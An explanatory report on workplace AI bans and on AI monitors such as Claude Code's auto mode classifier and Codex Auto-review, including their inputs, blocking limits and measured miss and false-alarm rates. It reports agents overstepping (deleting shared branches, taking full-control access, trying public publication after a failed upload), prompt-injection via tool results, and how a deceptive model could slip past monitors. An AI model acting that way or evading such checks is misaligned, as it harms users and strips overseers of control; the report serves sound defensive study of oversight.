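It is reasonable to expect some employees to keep using AI after a ban, because the ban does not remove the deadline or the slow approved software that made them want a chatbot. Bello and Hastings describe a US community bank where an employee used a personal account and a personal device to upload customers' names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. The bank reported the event to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in May 2026, blocked unapproved AI sites and tightened access to its data. A block on the bank's own network would not have applied to the employee's device, but tighter access might have kept the records off it.

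### Unsanctioned AI and the cost of a breach

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) put the average cost of a breach at $4.44 million. Canale and Soulis report its finding that organisations with high levels of unsanctioned AI paid $670,000 more per breach on average, which is about 15% of the overall average. Many arguments about unsanctioned AI cite the $670,000 figure.

This is a correlation, and it has obvious explanations besides the AI. A company that doesn't know which chatbots its staff use may not know which servers it owns either, and so may take longer to find an intruder. A company that investigates a breach more thoroughly will spend more and also discover more unsanctioned AI. Help Net Security's *Average global data breach cost now $4.44 million* (2025) adds, from the same report, that organisations that used AI and automation extensively in their security work saved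 an average of $1.9 million per breach. If the $670,000 is the cost of unsanctioned AI, then by the same reasoning buying AI security tools should save $1.9 million. But IBM sells such tools, and well-run companies may be more likely to own them.

The 2026 edition of IBM's report covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Because all of them had a breach, the data can't show whether unsanctioned AI makes a breach more likely. The data also can't show what a ban would do, since an organisation with a lot of unsanctioned AI may have banned it, ignored it or tried to replace it with something better.

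IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) reports that unsanctioned AI played a part in 43% of security incidents, more than double the share the year before. More than two-thirds of organisations had no process for limiting it. The average cost of breaches involving unsanctioned AI rose, as did the average cost of all breaches, which increased by 12% to $4.99 million. The growth to 43% suggests that the problem is spreading, though some of it may reflect investigators who now look for AI and previously did not.

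Banning staff from using AI cannot prevent some of the harm in IBM's report. IBM (2026) says that attackers used AI in one in four malicious breaches, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware, and that these breaches cost $6 million on average. An attacker can clone a finance director's voice whether or not anyone at the company uses a chatbot.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023 let economists observe what happened when a whole country lost a tool at once. The country's data protection authority blocked the chatbot on 1 April over privacy concerns and lifted the block at the end of the month after OpenAI responded. Programmers were easy to study because many of them store their code on GitHub, a website that keeps a public, timestamped record of changes.

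Kreitmeir and Raschky, at Monash University, estimated the ban's effect using a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how much Italian programmers' output changed after the ban and subtracted the change among programmers in nearby countries over the same days. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced all the countries equally.

The first version of *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studied more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France and reported that output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the ban. The fall was in "releases", finished versions of a program that other people can download. About 2.4% of users who listed an employer or other organisation published a release on a typical day, and the ban lowered this by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of these users'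 output showed no statistically significant change, and neither did the releases of users who listed no organisation. The effect was gone over the next three business days.

Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain, and compares Monday through Thursday before the ban with Monday through Thursday after it. They found no significant effect on overall output. Italian users did become less likely to close an issue (resolve a reported bug or request), but this result weakens when adjusted for the number of outcomes tested.

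Less experienced programmers, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The second result holds up well after correction for multiple tests. These programmers may have done better because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which it answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly. They also say it may have been a distraction.

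Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban and reached a different conclusion. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. When programmers lost access, their productivity, measured by new projects, code changes and requests to merge changes, fell by 6.4%, and their uptake of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. When access returned, they reviewed and discussed each other's work 9.6% more. Beginners, who had seemed better off without ChatGPT in the four-day study, gained the most productivity from having it.

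Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the length of time studied. Software development moves through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback, so four days may be too short for a loss to show. This is plausible, and a month is closer to what a company would experience under a lasting ban. But a longer window also leaves more time for something else to change in Italy and not in France or Portugal, and the two studies also use different comparison countries and measures of output. Both can fairly be read as showing an effect of a few per cent, but it is very uncertain which programmers were affected.

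Many Italians looked for a way around the block, such as a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that on the first working day after the ban, Google searches about VPNs rose 52 points on a relative scale above the level expected from trends elsewhere in the European Union. The average rise over that week was 21 points. The number of people using hard-to-block entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9%. People who searched for a VPN may not have used one, and the data don't show how many people were trying to reach ChatGPT for work, though the timing suggests that a good number were.

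This evidence applies only partly to a company's ban. Many employers block VPNs and Tor on their own computers, so staff would find those routes harder to use, but they could still use a personal phone. Italian programmers also kept access to other AI tools, including GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type. A company that blocked all of them would probably lose more. The chatbot that Italy blocked in 2023 was also much less capable than the agents a company would block now.

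### The work that a ban forgoes

Estimates of how much time AI saves in ordinary office work range from nothing measurable to several hours a week. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports suggestive evidence that workers who adopted Microsoft's Copilot assistant completed documents 5 to 25% faster. Someone who spends eight hours a week writing documents would save 24 minutes to two hours at that rate. Copilot users changed habits they could change alone, such as when they dealt with email, more than habits that required coordination with colleagues.

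Staff themselves report larger savings. In Section's January survey of knowledge workers at companies with more than 1,000 people in the US, the UK and Canada, 24% said AI saved them no time, 44% said it saved them less than four hours a week, and 32% said four hours or more. The average is about three and a half hours, or 9% of a 40-hour week, if we take the middle of each band in Section's chart and count 12 hours for everyone above those bands. This figure is probably too high, because people are bad at estimating how much time they saved and Section sells training that promises such savings.

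The savings workers report tend not to appear in economic data. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* summarises research by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that 41% of Danish workers in exposed occupations had used ChatGPT at work by the end of 2023, with no measurable effect on their earnings or hours. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes the effects in labour-market data as modest compared with those in experiments, and suggests that companies have to reorganise their work before larger effects appear. However, people can get more done without their earnings or hours changing, and most of this evidence predates the agents that companies use today.

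AI has larger effects in programming, where the gap between activity and results is also wider. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. If both figures applied to a team that used to make 100 code changes and publish ten releases in a quarter, it would now make 280 changes and publish 13 releases. Each release would contain about 22 changes instead of ten.

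More activity need not mean more finished work, because someone still has to decide what to build, review the changes, test them together and approve the release. If an agent triples the number of changes and the same two people review them, the changes wait in a queue. Some of the additional activity may also be unnecessary work, such as an abandoned attempt or a correction to the agent's own mistake. The 6.4% that Bonabi and colleagues found in Italy also measures activity, so the loss of finished software there may have been smaller.

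How much AI helps also depends on the task. Canale and Soulis contrast two experiments on AI coding tools. In one, programmers finished a well-defined exercise 55.8% faster with AI, while in the other, experienced programmers working on mature projects took 19% longer with it. The second experiment used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown may not apply to current ones, but it is a good reason to measure finished work before assuming that a ban would severely reduce output.

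For a software team, the 30% rise in releases is the better guide to how much output a ban would remove. A team that went from 13 releases back to 10 would lose 23% of its output. The loss might be greater at first, because people who have delegated a task for a year need time to resume it. It might be smaller if reviewers used the quieter period to clear their queue.

For an office department of 100 people, Section's figures imply a loss of up to 350 hours a week if everyone obeyed the ban. If the ban reduced AI use by only a third, and the savings fell in proportion, the staff who followed it would lose about 115 hours. Staff would still save the other 235, but by using accounts that the company did not choose and cannot inspect. A narrower restriction, such as keeping customer records out of public chatbots, would lose only the hours saved by using those records with the chatbots.

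## How an AI monitor checks another AI's actions

An AI monitor judges actions one at a time instead of ruling them out in advance. How well it judges depends heavily on what it is allowed to read, and developers have made different choices about this.

### From a record to a decision

The support employee's agent has summarised a customer's file and is about to email the summary to a colleague. The harness holds the email back and sends the monitor its text and the recipient's address. Some monitors also receive the employee's original request, the customer's file or the agent's explanation of what it is doing. The monitor compares all this with a policy. Because the monitor is a language model, the policy can be ordinary prose, such as "customer data may go only to colleagues who handle that account". Depending on the monitor's verdict, the harness then sends the email, refuses to send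 it, waits for a person to decide, or sends it and files a report.

The monitor needs the employee's request to tell whether the recipient is the colleague she meant, and the customer's file to check the summary against the original. But reading the file also exposes the monitor to anything an attacker has hidden there, such as a line stating that a manager has approved sending a copy outside the company.

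The information in the record also depends on which software produced it. A harness can log which tool the agent called and with what input, but not everything the tool then did. The operating system can log that a program opened a file and contacted a server, but not that an employee had asked for this.

### Checking before an action or reviewing it afterwards

A monitor can prevent an action only by checking it before the agent carries it out. The agent has to wait for this check, so the check needs to be quick, and it can use only information about what has happened so far. If an agent copies customer records into a temporary folder and uploads the folder ten steps later, the copying may look harmless when the monitor checks it.

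A monitor that reviews the session afterwards can consider the copying and the upload together. Since nobody is waiting, it can also be a slower and more capable model. OpenAI uses such a monitor on its internal coding agents. IT Brief Australia reports that the monitor runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviews the agents' tool use and internal reasoning within 30 minutes of the end of a session, and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers. By then an agent may already have sent the email, so the review mainly helps limit the damage and prevent a repeat.

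Reviewing an action afterwards works best when someone can still undo it. Code is a good example, because version control software keeps earlier versions of each file and a team can inspect a change before customers run it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes automated code review as a complement to monitoring an agent's actions and reasoning, since agents produce more code than people can check thoroughly.

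Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives another reason to monitor both a model's actions and its reasoning. Checking actions can stop a model that hides its motives, as long as the action itself breaks a rule, while reading its reasoning can reveal bad intentions behind actions that look harmless.

### Which actions Claude Code checks

Claude Code originally asked its user to approve most commands and file changes. Users approved 93% of these requests, which suggests that many had stopped reading them. Others switched the requests off. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a separate model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), published on the day of the launch, described it as an alternative to switching the requests off. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, most interactive sessions in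 recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode.

Most actions never reach the classifier. The program first applies fixed rules, which the user or the company can write. A rule can forbid a command, require a person's approval for it or allow it. Auto mode suspends rules that allow too much, such as one that allows every Python program, because a Python program can do almost anything. Next, the program lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, since the user can review and reverse the edits later. Changes to certain files in that folder, including the agent's own settings files, still need the classifier's approval.

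The classifier judges the remaining actions, mainly commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. For example, an agent might fix a bug by editing two project files, run the team's test command, which a rule allows, and then try to download a script from an unfamiliar website and run it. The classifier would judge only that last step and, by default, block it.

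Anthropic originally built the classifier to work in two stages. The first is a quick check that answers "block" or "allow" without any reasoning and is instructed to lean towards blocking. Most actions pass. If the quick check flags an action, the same model receives the same text with a different final instruction and reasons step by step before deciding. Reasoning about every command would be slow and expensive, while a cautious quick check on its own would block a lot of harmless work. In Anthropic's tests, the reasoning step cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, though it also let a few more dangerous ones through. It reviews only flagged actions, so it cannot catch a dangerous action that the quick check has allowed.

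The policy is a list of rules in plain English. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* distinguishes between hard and soft rules. Hard rules, such as the built-in one against sending confidential data externally, block an action whatever the user writes. A written exception or an explicit request from the user can override soft rules, such as the built-in one against releasing software to customers. By default, the classifier treats everything outside the current project as external, so a company can list the code repositories, storage and internal websites it trusts. The classifier ignores any of these settings stored in the project folder, because an attacker could otherwise plant an exception in a shared project.

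To apply a rule, the classifier has to work out what a command would do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier judges the script's contents. If the agent joins several commands into one line, the classifier treats the whole line as one action. Otherwise an agent could hide a deletion in a command that looks harmless.

Several default rules protect the oversight itself. For example, the classifier blocks attempts to alter the session record, type into Claude Code's own interface, or start another agent that runs without approvals or a sandbox.

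A separate scanner checks for prompt injection in the text that tools return, such as a web page or a file, before the agent reads it. If the text looks like an attempt to control the agent, the scanner leaves it in place but adds a warning telling the agent to distrust it and keep to the user's request. An attacker therefore has to get past the scanner, mislead the agent and produce an action that the classifier accepts.

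An agent can also delegate part of its work to a helper agent, which makes authorisation harder to judge. The helper receives the main agent's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so any task looks as if the user had requested it. The classifier therefore checks the task before the helper starts, while the user's real request is still available for comparison. It then checks the helper's actions as they happen and reviews them all at the end, in case something the helper read has taken control of it. If the final review finds a problem, the main agent still gets the helper's report, but with a warning attached.

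### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls.

An agent's explanation could lead the classifier to allow an action it should block. An agent about to delete a server might write that the user implicitly approved this earlier, or that the server definitely belongs to the agent. Without these statements, the classifier has to judge the deletion rather than the agent's justification for it.

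Attackers plant instructions in tool results. Suppose the agent opens a file containing an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address for validation, and follows it. The classifier never reads the file, but it can still flag the action because the user didn't ask for passwords to be sent to an outside address.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. Adding explanations and tool results made it worse at detecting actions that went beyond what the user wanted, perhaps because the text was longer and contained the agent's own account of events. When the classifier received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

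The main drawback of leaving out tool results is that the classifier often can't determine where a detail came from. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have found it through a proper search or made it up. When the agent looks up whether a repository is public, the classifier doesn't receive the answer. The classifier blocks a command to delete a whole folder if the command refers to the folder by a variable whose value the classifier can't determine. The agent then has to repeat the command with the folder's full name.

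Anthropic has since restored some of this information by having ordinary software collect it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the classifier receives information about whether a project contains uncommitted work before the agent runs a command that could discard it, and about whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted. Short facts like these should give an attacker far less room for hostile instructions than a whole web page would.

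OpenAI made a different choice for Auto-review, the equivalent feature in its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer typically reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates and the relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts, though it rarely does. This reviewer could find job abc123 in an earlier search result, but it also reads text that an attacker may have written.

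*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. It doesn't say whether planted text, the agent's own words or something else misled the reviewer, so the finding doesn't settle which design is safer.

### What the user wants and what the user has authorised

In an example that Anthropic adapted from its log of internal incidents, a user asked an AI agent to "clean up old branches". Developers keep branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code, on their own computers and on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those whose names matched a pattern and tried to delete them.

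The deletion would leave fewer old branches, as the user wanted. But the user didn't say which branches to delete and may have meant only those on their own computer. Deleting branches on the server can destroy a colleague's work. Auto mode would therefore block the deletion. Its rules treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

The rule on deleting branches from a server requires the user to name both the operation and its target. "Delete test-1 and test-2 from the server" should be enough, but "you can delete branches" is too general. The approval covers only that deletion, unless the user grants a standing permission. Similarly, asking "can we fix this?" does not yet authorise a fix.

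In another case at Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent chose a role with full control of the account. The role would have worked, but the classifier blocked it because nobody had asked for that much access.

Users can also forbid things in conversation. If a user writes "don't push" (don't upload code to the server), the classifier blocks uploads that it would otherwise allow. The agent can't lift this limit by deciding that the reason for it no longer applies. But the classifier finds such limits by rereading the conversation, so a limit, unlike a fixed rule, can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space.

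When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that the classifier had let through, it found that in most cases the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the conversation as permission. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the version on the server. Anthropic has tried rewording the classifier's instructions but hasn't found wording that does more good than harm.

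### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a refusal instead of the tool's result. In most sessions the refusal includes the rule the action broke. It also includes an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. In the branch example, the agent might list the branches and ask the user which to delete. After a false alarm, the agent usually makes one more attempt and the session continues.

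However, a blocked agent may try something worse next. An agent at Anthropic failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the publication, and the user decided what to do next. The first upload was an ordinary failure, not a block, but a blocked agent has the same reason to try another way.

After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user to decide. The company can't change either number. Once the user approves an action, auto mode resumes. If the classifier fails to return a verdict, the program refuses the action.

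When a job runs unattended, such as overnight, the agent may have nobody to ask. In the original design, the run ended when it reached either limit. Anthropic has since changed this so that the agent carries on working, though the blocked action still doesn't run. A long job can now continue through a series of false alarms, but an unattended agent can also keep trying to get past the classifier. A company worried about this can have a script respond to each refusal, for example by alerting someone.

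### Reviewing only what leaves the sandbox

OpenAI's Auto-review relies more on a sandbox. Codex can edit files in certain folders and run commands there without network access, and the reviewer judges only requests to go beyond those limits. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from internal use at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After four refusals Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The proportions depend on the work and on how the company sets up the sandbox.

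Deleting branches from a server requires network access, so the request would normally go to the reviewer. Deleting a file in a permitted folder would not go to the reviewer, even if it were the only copy. If the reviewer receives too many routine requests, OpenAI advises companies to adjust the sandbox, for example by permitting another folder or allowing one specific command. It advises against teaching the reviewer to approve such requests more readily.

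Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in the same turn. The user can then approve a single retry of one refused action. The reviewer takes this approval into account but can refuse again if the action breaks a rule that the company's policy doesn't let users waive.

### Rules, filters and guardian agents

A fixed rule against deleting branches on the server would block even a deletion that the user had explicitly requested. Fixed rules therefore suit actions that a company never wants, while a model or a person can judge the uncertain cases. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes such a policy for the company's own agents, which can contact expected websites freely, cannot contact certain others, and need approval for unfamiliar ones.

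A content filter, such as data-loss prevention software, would allow the command to delete the branches because the command contains no password or card number. A filter also doesn't account for why data is being sent. It might flag a password that an agent has to send to sign in to a payment service, just as it would flag the same password being sent to a stranger. By default, auto mode's classifier allows the sign-in and blocks the leak.

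Security teams already use detectors of unusual behaviour on ordinary networks, and can use them to monitor agents too. In IT Brew, Andrew Tannenbaum, who co-leads the cyber-security practice at the law firm A&O Shearman, gives unexpectedly heavy use of computing power as an example of what such tools look for. They can flag a problem that nobody has written a rule for. But deleting a dozen branches would look unusual only if the agent rarely deletes any, and a legitimate year-end job might look more unusual.

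Meghan Hollis, the Gartner analyst, recommends a "guardian agent", which she describes as a tool that combines AI-based and fixed checks to watch how agents interact with data, people and other software. The term mainly describes several of these controls used together rather than a new mechanism. Auto mode and its fixed rules come close to this description, but they cover only Claude Code, and a company with agents from several suppliers would probably want one tool for all of them.

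A monitoring tool can't depend entirely on what each agent records about itself. AI Defense, which the security company Sysdig released in November 2026, combines records from the agent's harness with records from the operating system's kernel, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*. Sysdig says that the kernel registers about seven processes for every action in an agent's log. If the log records a test run, and the kernel records show that one of the processes for that action contacted an unknown server, the company has a reason to investigate. AI Defense can allow an action, block it or hold it for approval.

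These are the vendor's claims, not the results of an independent test. The figure of seven processes suggests that a process missing from the agent's log is usually harmless, so the tool still has to identify which differences matter.

### Monitors that share the agent's weaknesses

Monitors often run on a model from the same developer as the AI they watch, and the two can be the same model. When Claude Code's auto mode launched, its classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also listed among the models that could run the agent. The default classifier is now Claude Sonnet 5, but Claude Code may use the agent's own model if Sonnet 5 is unavailable. OpenAI's reviewer also runs on an OpenAI model.

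Models with similar training may make similar mistakes. Wording that misleads the agent might also mislead the monitor, and both might wrongly judge the same command safe. The monitor would then be most likely to miss the mistakes it is meant to catch. Tests with artificial attacks could miss this problem because the attacks may not resemble the agent's mistakes in real work.

The usual reply is that the agent and the monitor have different inputs and different tasks. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent under pressure to complete a task may treat the need for approval as another obstacle, whereas the monitor only has to decide whether an action should run. Anthropic's classifier never reads the web page that misled the agent. Even a monitor using the same model as the agent might block it from sending passwords to a stranger if the monitor had to judge only that action.

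This reply is convincing for planted text and the agent's excuses, at least when the monitor doesn't read them. It is weaker for the user's messages, which both models read. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor misjudged what the user had approved. That doesn't prove the models' similarity caused these misses, since an unrelated model might also misread "clean up the PR". Both models also read the project's standing instructions, so an attacker who alters that file can influence both.

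Different inputs also do little against a model that deliberately hides its purpose. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do the damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer is not involved. They recommend monitoring the model's reasoning as well.

A company could also use a monitor from another developer, though it would then have to send records of its agents' work to a second supplier. To help decide whether this is worthwhile, the company could test several developers' models on actions that the original monitor wrongly allowed. If the other models miss the same actions, the cause is probably an ambiguous request or missing context, and changing the supplier would not help much.

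## Measuring a monitor's errors: false alarms, misses and rare harm

Suppliers usually summarise a monitor's accuracy in one or two percentages. These can be correct and still mislead a buyer, because the share of alarms that are false depends heavily on how rare harmful actions are, and harmful actions are far more common in many tests than in ordinary work.

### Error rates and precision

Each of a monitor's two kinds of mistake has its own rate:

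false positive rate = harmless actions blocked ÷ all harmless actions

false negative rate = harmful actions allowed ÷ all harmful actions

For a monitor that only reports actions, "flagged" replaces "blocked". Neither rate means much alone, since a monitor that blocked everything would never miss anything. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) tested standard intrusion detectors on computers that run agents, and some came close to this extreme. The broadest caught most or all of the attack operations, but one of them, STIDE, also flagged 26 of 28 clean cases.

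Someone who receives an alarm needs to know how likely it is to concern a harmful action. This is the monitor's precision:

precision = harmful actions blocked ÷ all actions blocked

It depends on the two error rates and on the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful:

precision = base rate × (1 − false negative rate) ÷ [base rate × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate]

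The part before the division sign is the share of all actions that are harmful and blocked. The square brackets add the share that are harmless and blocked.

### Anthropic's test of auto mode

In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for Claude Code's auto mode. It measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' use. It measured misses on 52 real actions in which an agent overreached, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data, many of them disguised.

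| Test set | Error measured | Quick check alone | Quick check plus reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Harmful actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data thefts | Harmful actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The last column shows the results users get. For every 10,000 harmless actions, the reasoning step releases about 810 that the quick check would have blocked. It also releases five or six of the 52 dangerous actions.

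Most monitors have a trade-off between misses and false alarms. Suppose a monitor gives each action a suspicion score from 0 to 100. A company that blocks everything above 30 will stop more thefts than one that blocks everything above 80, but it will also stop more ordinary work. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Reducing both requires a better monitor or better information about the action.

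The 17% is nine misses out of 52. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is wide, from about 9% to 30%. The interval for the 1,000 synthetic thefts is much narrower, about 4% to 7%, but those cases are artificial. The 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of misses out of 52, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic doesn't explain the figure, but may have averaged several runs.

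Small samples also make false-alarm rates imprecise. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tests Claude models on faulty code changes that look plausible, but it measures false alarms on only 35 correct changes. One more false alarm would raise the rate by almost three percentage points.

A confidence interval accounts only for chance, and Anthropic's test has other weaknesses. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it, so the set leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also adjusted the quick check using the same 52 actions, so its result is probably somewhat better than it would be on new actions.

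The 0.4% false positive rate is uncertain too. Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls include actions that the classifier never judges, such as reading a file. If half the calls were exempt, the rate among the actions it did judge would be 0.8%. Anthropic's employees may also give their agents different work than customers do.

Given the 17% figure, Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for users who had switched off all approval requests, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully review every action.

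### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

Imagine a company whose agents take 500,000 actions a day, of which ten are harmful, and whose monitor checks all of them. The base rate is one in 50,000. If Anthropic's figures for real actions applied to this company, the results would be:

| Monitor | Harmless actions blocked per day | Harmful actions blocked, out of ten | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
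| Quick check alone | About 42,500 | 9.3 | 0.02% |
| Quick check plus reasoning | About 2,000 | 8.3 | 0.4% |

Even with the reasoning step, only about one block in 240 would stop something harmful. The monitor would block a small percentage of harmless actions, but there are so many of them that these false alarms would far outnumber the ten harmful actions. Catching all ten would raise the precision only to 0.5% (10 correct blocks out of 2,010). For half of the blocks to be correct, the monitor would have to block no more than about one harmless action in 60,000.

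Long before companies had AI agents to monitor, Stefan Axelsson made this base-rate argument about intrusion detection software, which looks for attackers on computers and networks.

The base rate in the example is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If 1,000 of the 500,000 actions were harmful, the same monitor would block 830 of them along with about 2,000 harmless ones, and its precision would be 29%. Nobody has a reliable base rate for agents in ordinary office work, so a company should try several values.

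A monitor with low precision can still be useful. Auto mode usually responds to a false alarm by having the agent try another way, so 2,000 false blocks a day may be tolerable when spread over thousands of sessions. They would be much harder to manage if a person had to read each one. The reasoning step lets through about one more harmful action a day but avoids some 40,500 false blocks. That trade-off is good if the action deletes a scratch folder, but possibly terrible if it publishes the customer database.

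### A harder test by outside researchers

Auto mode did much worse in an independent test in April 2026. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave an agent 128 requests for routine IT work, many deliberately vague. In one, the user asked the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also held similarly named jobs the agent was supposed to leave alone. A fixed rule determined which jobs, files, services or branches each request covered.

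The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 went beyond the request, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, a false negative rate of 81.0%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 legitimate actions, a false positive rate of 19.8%.

Some of the misses were edits in the project folder, which the classifier never checks. Of the 160 actions it did check, it allowed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. The false positive rate is higher here because the calculation leaves out harmless edits that the classifier could not have blocked. If Anthropic's 10,000 calls include unchecked ones, leaving those out would raise its 0.4% rate too.

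Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their results directly with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. Their labels are also imperfect, as a Claude model classified the actions and a person who checked 50 of them agreed on 44. Anthropic has since changed the classifier. Still, a company whose staff give agents vague instructions about shared systems should probably expect a miss rate above 17%.

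In the test, auto mode was stricter when a request concerned a higher-risk environment, such as a production system. The miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but the false positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Across all tasks, the agent completed 32.8% safely with auto mode and 29.7% without any checks.

The precision in this test was 55%, since 27 of the 49 blocks were correct. This is far higher than the 0.4% in the example above, even though both error rates are much worse, because 56% of the actions in the test were harmful. At the example's base rate, a monitor with these error rates would block about 99,000 harmless actions a day to stop two harmful ones. A buyer can therefore learn very little about daily use from a supplier's report of high precision in a test where half the actions are harmful.

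### Comparing auto mode with human approval

A monitor that misses 17% of harmful actions may still do better than the person it replaces. Before making auto mode the default for most plans in August 2026, Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid software testers a coding task. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not run anything dangerous.

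Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked just six that auto mode had allowed. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have blocked 89.6%, about 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode alone.

About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered at least 50 requests. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a plausible explanation for the testers' lower rate, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Those who had already answered at least 50 requests may have been less careful from the start.

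People also seem to pay more attention to some decisions than to others. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. This suggests that a person who approves a few important decisions might do much better than one who clicks through dozens of commands. However, the 39% doesn't measure how well users detect danger, because they may reject a plan when they dislike its design.

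The study's setting probably made people look worse than they are. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a mistake. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused in the same sessions, so the 89% is hard to judge. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepted that asking people to approve every few steps does not work, but pointed out that auto mode still let 11% through and asked for more independent confirmation.

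Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The model found serious harm, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

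This supports the laboratory result but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and the comparison covers only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode produced 63 seriously harmful sessions out of the same total. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful shares of flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode had prevented no serious harm. The comparison could also make auto mode look less safe than it is. Outsiders can't tell unless Anthropic publishes the number of flagged sessions and the total number of sessions in each mode.

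### Tests with deliberate attacks

Results on accidental overreach are weak evidence of how well a monitor copes with an attacker. Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Apollo then retested auto mode on attacks that Anthropic had never received.

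Anthropic reports that, on these new attacks, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Its overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that includes attacks Anthropic had used to improve the classifier. If the miss rate on the new attacks alone had also started at 12%, it would have fallen to about 8%. Anthropic doesn't report whether the stronger classifier blocks more harmless work.

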